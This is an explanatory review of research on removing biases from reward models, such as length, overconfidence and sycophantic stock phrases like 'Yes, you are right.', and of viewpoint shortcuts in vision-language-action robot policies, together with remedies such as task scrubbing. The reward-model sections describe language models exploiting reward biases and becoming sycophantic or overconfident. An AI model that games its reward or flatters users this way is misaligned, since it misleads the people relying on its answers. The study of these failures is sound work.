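In the first language model, the reward for length had limited the increase in confidence, so removing it doubles that increase. In the second, removing it has no side effect. The reward model and the correction are the same in both cases, so testing them on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish the two outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result that holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

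They also demonstrated the effect in training by rewarding Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with scores from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a penalty for each token. They ran each of three penalty strengths four times. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on the open-ended factual questions in TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

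This is good evidence that correcting length can harm other behaviour, but the experiment used a simple penalty instead of projection. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could explain some of the lost accuracy without any change in confidence. Sycophancy did not change significantly, so not every bias grew.

The evidence on existing corrections is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues report that the projection used by Fein and colleagues still improved the selected answers for four of five reward models. A calibration method by Huang and colleagues did worse. It reduced the correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but it made all four newer reward models penalise length among answers to the same prompt, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original.

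Projection can also change the size of the rewards without changing their order, which leaves accuracy on a ranking benchmark the same. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the three combined corrections cut the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 10.68 to 5.52. Halving every reward has the same effect on training as doubling β, so the language model would move less from its starting point.

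Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two language models, through best-of-N selection or a short training run, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with answer quality. A bias that nobody measured could still have grown.

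### Removing the bias during training

Projection needs only a trained reward model and some contrast pairs. Other methods change the reward model's training from the start, which takes more compute but lets the whole network adapt.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, who are not the group behind HEX, want a reward that would stay the same if only the bias feature changed. Testing this directly would require, for instance, a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that was otherwise identical. They instead enforce a weaker condition, that the reward be independent of length. They sort answers into length groups and minimise

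L_preference + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

where P_m is the distribution of rewards in group m and the sum covers all pairs of groups. Unlike the comparison of two halves of a representation by Müller and Berens, this use of MMD does measure dependence on the bias feature.

A conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers, much as the medical methods condition on the diagnosis. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared in the chosen answer 80% of the time and in the rejected answer otherwise. After ordinary reward training, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7% of test prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The user's suggestion was always correct in this dataset, so the experiment measured the use of a stock phrase and did not test the harder problem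 of deciding when to agree.

The conditional version did worse than the unconditional one on film reviews in which a topic such as music was linked to positive sentiment. It lowered average accuracy on reviews mentioning the topic from 74% to 58%, while the unconditional version raised it to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions exceeded 97%.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, divide the representation into two parts. They use HSIC to make one part independent of a bias label, then train the reward model only on that part. They prove that the division can recover all the unbiased information if the bias label affects the other part strongly enough. In tests where the link between the stock phrase and the correct answer varied, their method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for the MMD penalty and 47%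 for ordinary training.

A product of experts needs no bias labels. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) train a main reward model with 7 billion parameters alongside a bias model with 560 million. They give the bias model a higher learning rate and add random noise to its word embeddings. The noise obscures an answer's meaning but not its length, so the bias model should mostly learn length. They discard the bias model before training the language model. Other simple patterns may also survive the noise, which would leave the main model with less training signal to learn them, even if they are useful.

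Li and colleagues use mutual information instead. Their method, DIR, trains a classifier to predict whether the chosen answer is the longer one from Δh, the difference between the two answers' hidden states. The reward model's loss includes a penalty equal to the average of

log q(b | Δh) − log q(b̃ | Δh)

where q is the classifier's probability, b is the true length label and b̃ is a label drawn from the same minibatch. If both labels are equally common and the classifier gives the right one 90% probability, the penalty averages 1.10. At 50% it is zero. Because Δh always runs from the rejected answer to the chosen one, a reward model can rank every pair correctly without revealing which answer is longer.

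DIR reduced the correlation between reward and length only from 0.53 to 0.47 on RM-Bench, another test of reward models. Li and colleagues then trained two language models with different rewards and averaged their accuracy over nine benchmarks:

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Skywork reward model | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Product of experts (Shen and colleagues) | 63.1% | 57.9% |
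| Fixed length penalty | 61.4% | 56.5% |
| DIR (Li and colleagues) | 66.2% | 59.3% |

DIR leads in both columns, but about three quarters of its gain over the first baseline comes from TriviaQA, where the Skywork reward model also produced a large improvement. The gains in the second column are spread more evenly across benchmarks.

They also tried removing the length and sycophancy biases together, after adding the stock phrase to 40% of the training answers. On a test that put the phrase in the wrong answer, accuracy was 82.6% with ordinary training, 88.6% when DIR targeted sycophancy alone and 84.4% when it targeted both biases. The correlation with length was 0.48 with ordinary training, 0.42 when DIR targeted length alone and 0.44 when it targeted both.

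## Camera viewpoint in robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually build one by training a pretrained vision-language model on recordings of robots performing tasks. They often add a separate network, called an action expert, to produce the movements.

If each task in the training data was filmed from a different camera position, a robot policy can identify the task from the viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on a real arm in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They fine-tuned the robot policy π0 on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they asked for the second task from viewpoint A, the robot did the first task instead.

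*APT* (2026) explains why ordinary training allows this. If a is the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction, then

0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The middle expression measures how much the instruction adds to the image when predicting the action. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If the viewpoint always reveals the task, this uncertainty is zero, and a policy that ignores the instruction can reach the same training loss as one that follows it.

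Standard tests can hide the problem. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. A newer model called π0.5 still succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 96.9% with instructions. In the part of LIBERO where every task has the same scene, it succeeded only 10.2% of the time without instructions.

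Viewpoints that never appeared in training cause a separate problem, domain shift. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which camera changes lowered success rates from over 90% to below 30%.

### The crossed test

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) adopts a test by Xing and colleagues with two LIBERO tasks, in which a robot arm must pick up a bowl from different places. Training pairs task A with viewpoint A and task B with viewpoint B. The crossed test swaps the viewpoints, so every episode is bias-conflicting.

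The shortcut rate is the share of crossed episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the viewpoint. In LIBERO, an episode counts as a shortcut if the gripper is closer to the wrong bowl location when it first closes. A robot can also fail without taking the shortcut. SmolVLA, a small model, had a shortcut rate of 0% at the largest viewpoint difference but succeeded in only 10% of crossed episodes.

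On the same training data, π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA had shortcut rates of 99% to 100%. Gerigk and colleagues also replaced the vision-language model inside SmolVLA and kept the rest of the design. An earlier version of SmolVLA's original vision-language model gave a shortcut rate of 45%, while PaliGemma, which π0 uses, made SmolVLA the most prone to the shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of these models, but SmolVLA had a high shortcut rate and little success with it.

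Pretraining the action expert also seems to help. SmolVLA with a randomly initialised action expert averaged 17% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Gerigk and colleagues describe this version as free of shortcuts, but at least one run must have used shortcuts often.

### Action margin

Gerigk and colleagues propose a way to estimate susceptibility without running the robot:

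1. For each training pairing, average the action expert's final-layer representations over the first frames of the recordings.
2. Combine the images from one task with the instruction for the other, and record the new representation h.
3. Compare its distances to the two averages:

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Here c_task is the average for the pairing with the same instruction, and c_cue is the average for the pairing with the same viewpoint. If the averages are 4 apart and h is 3 from c_task and 1 from c_cue, the action margin m is 0.5. A positive margin means h is closer to the task suggested by the viewpoint.

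Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the average margin and the shortcut rate had a Kendall's tau of 0.83, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, this means that more than 90% of pairs of combinations have the same order on both measures. The 21 combinations are not independent, because five of the seven models are versions of SmolVLA.

Gerigk and colleagues also used the margin to help locate the shortcut inside a model. They blocked the action expert's access to one kind of input at a time, layer by layer, and measured how the margin changed. In the three models they plotted, images pushed the representation toward the task associated with the viewpoint in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction largely reversed this shift in later layers, but the reversal was weak or absent in models prone to the shortcut.

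### Task scrubbing

Their remedy, task scrubbing, aims to strengthen the influence of the instruction. It adds a classifier to the visual part of the model during training:

1. The visual encoder converts the images from all cameras into vectors called visual tokens, and a projection prepares them for the language model.
2. The method averages these tokens into one vector and normalises it.
3. A two-layer network predicts the task from this vector, without access to the instruction.
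4. A gradient reversal layer trains the visual part of the model to make that prediction fail.

The total loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_task is the classifier's loss and w is a weight chosen by the designer. The reversal layer supplies the minus sign that the visual part needs. Both the classifier and the policy train from the start, without the delay that helped the question-only adversary.

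SmolVLA normally keeps its visual encoder fixed, so the reversed gradient would have no weights to update. Gerigk and colleagues therefore add a small trainable adapter to the projection. The adapter's last layer starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

The instruction still identifies the task, so the policy doesn't need to get that information from the image. But removing all information about the viewpoint could hurt performance, because the policy needs the camera's approximate position to convert a location in the image into a movement.

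### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The table gives results for the largest viewpoint difference in LIBERO, averaged over three training runs. Each entry shows the result for ordinary training first, then the result for task scrubbing.

| Model | Crossed success | Shortcut rate | In-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA, earlier vision-language model | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
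| SmolVLA, random action expert | 4% → 64% | 17% → 0% | 34% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Task scrubbing eliminates the shortcut in every model except π0.5, where one of the three runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%. For π0, success on crossed pairings is still 21 points below in-distribution success, so the unfamiliar pairing causes failures even when the robot attempts the right task.

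The gains in SmolVLA's in-distribution success are harder to interpret because Gerigk and colleagues did not report a run that used the adapter without the reversed gradient. Some of the improvement may come from having more trainable visual weights.

They also tested other visual cues. In a second simulator, the background colour indicated whether to place a cube on the left or right. On a real two-armed robot, the cue was the colour of a cup, either alone or together with a towel in the background.

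| Cue | Model | Crossed success | Shortcut rate | In-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated background | SmolVLA | 5% → 86% | 0% → 0% | 98% → 95% |
| | SmolVLA, earlier vision-language model | 0% → 83% | 100% → 0% | 90% → 89% |
| | SmolVLA, random action expert | 0% → 45% | 100% → 0% | 95% → 50% |
| | π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| | π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
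| Real cup colour | SmolVLA | 77.5% → 95% | 0% → 2.5% | 95% → 95% |
| | SmolVLA, earlier vision-language model | 57.5% → 87.5% | 17.5% → 0% | 95% → 90% |
| Real cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| | SmolVLA, earlier vision-language model | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

With the simulated background, two models lost 40 and 45 points of in-distribution success. The real-robot results are better, but they cover only two versions of SmolVLA, with one training run per condition and 40 crossed trials each. None of these experiments tested the camera's viewpoint.

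All the simulated results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because Gerigk and colleagues chose w for each model by its success on the crossed test, using one training run. The chosen weights range from 0.175 to 12. Gerigk and colleagues reused the LIBERO weights on the real robot, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to choose w from in-distribution data alone.

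### Instability instead of erasure

During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to chance or below, as did the accuracy of a second classifier that learned alongside it without affecting the encoder. But linear probes fitted after training could still identify the task from the visual tokens.

Elazar and Goldberg regarded a similar result in tweets as a failure of the adversary. Gerigk and colleagues instead make it part of their explanation, arguing that the adversary keeps changing how the visual tokens represent the task, so the action expert cannot rely on them for long. The instruction represents the task the same way throughout training and becomes the easier signal to use.

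A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the encoder represents viewpoint A by the number a and viewpoint B by −a. The adversary multiplies this number by c and answers "A" if the result is positive. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−ac)). With equal learning rates and very small steps, training changes the two numbers at the rates

da/dt = −cs and dc/dt = as, where s = 1/(1 + e^(ac))

These changes leave a² + c² constant, so the pair (a, c) moves around a circle. It starts at (1, 0) and passes through (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Halfway round, viewpoint A has the number that used to represent viewpoint B. The adversary classifies every image correctly for part of the cycle and incorrectly for the rest. A new classifier fitted at almost any moment would classify every image correctly, because a is rarely zero. But an action expert that had learned to treat positive numbers as task A would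 have to reverse the rule each time the sign changed.

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, found cycling of this kind in a small linear model. When they trained the encoder to make the adversary uncertain instead of wrong, the same model converged. On photographs of faces, this method reduced recovery of the lighting direction from 57% to 40%, while face recognition accuracy stayed at 89%. If task scrubbing works because of instability, this better method of erasure might protect a robot policy less, but Gerigk and colleagues did not test it.

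Their main evidence that the policy shifts toward the instruction is a measure called language share:

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

S_L is how far swapping the instruction moves the action representation along the line between the two tasks, and S_V is how far swapping the viewpoint moves it. The instruction's share is S_L / (S_L + S_V), so if S_L is 3 and S_V is 1, the share is 0.75. The share rose sharply under task scrubbing but rose too little, or fell, under ordinary training.

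However, a high language share does not guarantee that the robot follows the instruction. Gerigk and colleagues also directly penalised the action expert's attention to the image. This raised the language share above 90% in every model they tested, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in 79%.

Task scrubbing might also work by making the visual signal fainter, so that a probe can still find it but the policy learns from it more slowly. Fitting a probe at one point in training and testing it at later points would help distinguish this explanation from instability. If instability is the right explanation, the protection may not last, because later fine-tuning the policy on the same data without the adversary could bring the shortcut back.

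### Earlier adversaries in robotics

Gerigk and colleagues state that this kind of adversarial training had not been applied in related robotics settings, but there are close precedents. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) used gradient reversal to help a simulated agent learn from demonstrations filmed from a different camera angle. The stated aim was the usual zero mutual information between the representation and the environment it came from.

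*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) targets policies that repeat their previous action. For example, in a recording of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green, the action changes only once. A policy that always copies the last action makes one mistake on this recording but would never start the car. The adversary predicts the previous action and receives the correct next action as an extra input, so the training aims to make the representation independent of the previous action given the correct next one. Gerigk and colleagues do not use this conditional form of independence.

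Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDex*, trained a vision-language-action model on recordings of human and robot hands, with an adversary that predicted which kind of hand was in use. Adding the adversary raised success from 15% to 50% on unseen objects and from 30% to 60% in an unseen environment, with 20 trials per test. Their evidence that the representation changed is a plot in which the different hands overlap more. They don't report fitting a new classifier to the finished representation, so the gains could come from either erasure or instability.

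### Remedies that the study does not compare

The attention penalty is the only alternative that Gerigk and colleagues tested. The most obvious one they left out is better training data. When Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, π0's crossed success on the real arm rose from 20% to 75%, with no remaining shortcuts. When they instead used software to generate each scene from the other viewpoint, it rose to 55%.

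*Breaking Lock-In* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) recommends almost the opposite of task scrubbing. The method penalises the visual encoder for moving away from its pretrained weights, to preserve its ability to recognise what an instruction refers to. After training only on a green mug, their version of π0.5 handled a red or blue mug correctly in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 9 of 20 without the penalty. At test time, they also run the policy with both the old and the new instruction and exaggerate the difference between its predictions. The policy succeeded in switching from the right cup to the left in 14 of 20 trials with this step and 0 of 20 without it.

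Fang and colleagues use a similar contrast between predictions with and without an instruction. This method raised π0.5's success rate on new instructions in familiar scenes from 13.2% to 21.7%. *AC-VLA* (2026) reports that success on new tasks with a real robot rose from 35% to 82.5%, while in-distribution success fell from 93.7% to 88.7%. The tests differ too much to rank the methods by these results.

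Greater reliance on the instruction can also create a new shortcut. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects away from their training positions, and π0.5 usually reached for the named object's old position. By a strict count, it reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. This rose to 64 when they blocked the action expert's direct access to the instruction, which could still influence the action through the image tokens. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) likewise found that changing the instruction can trigger another behaviour from the training data that does not satisfy the request. The crossed tests by Gerigk and colleagues change the viewpoint or colours but do not move the targets, so a policy that had memorised one movement for each instruction could still do well.
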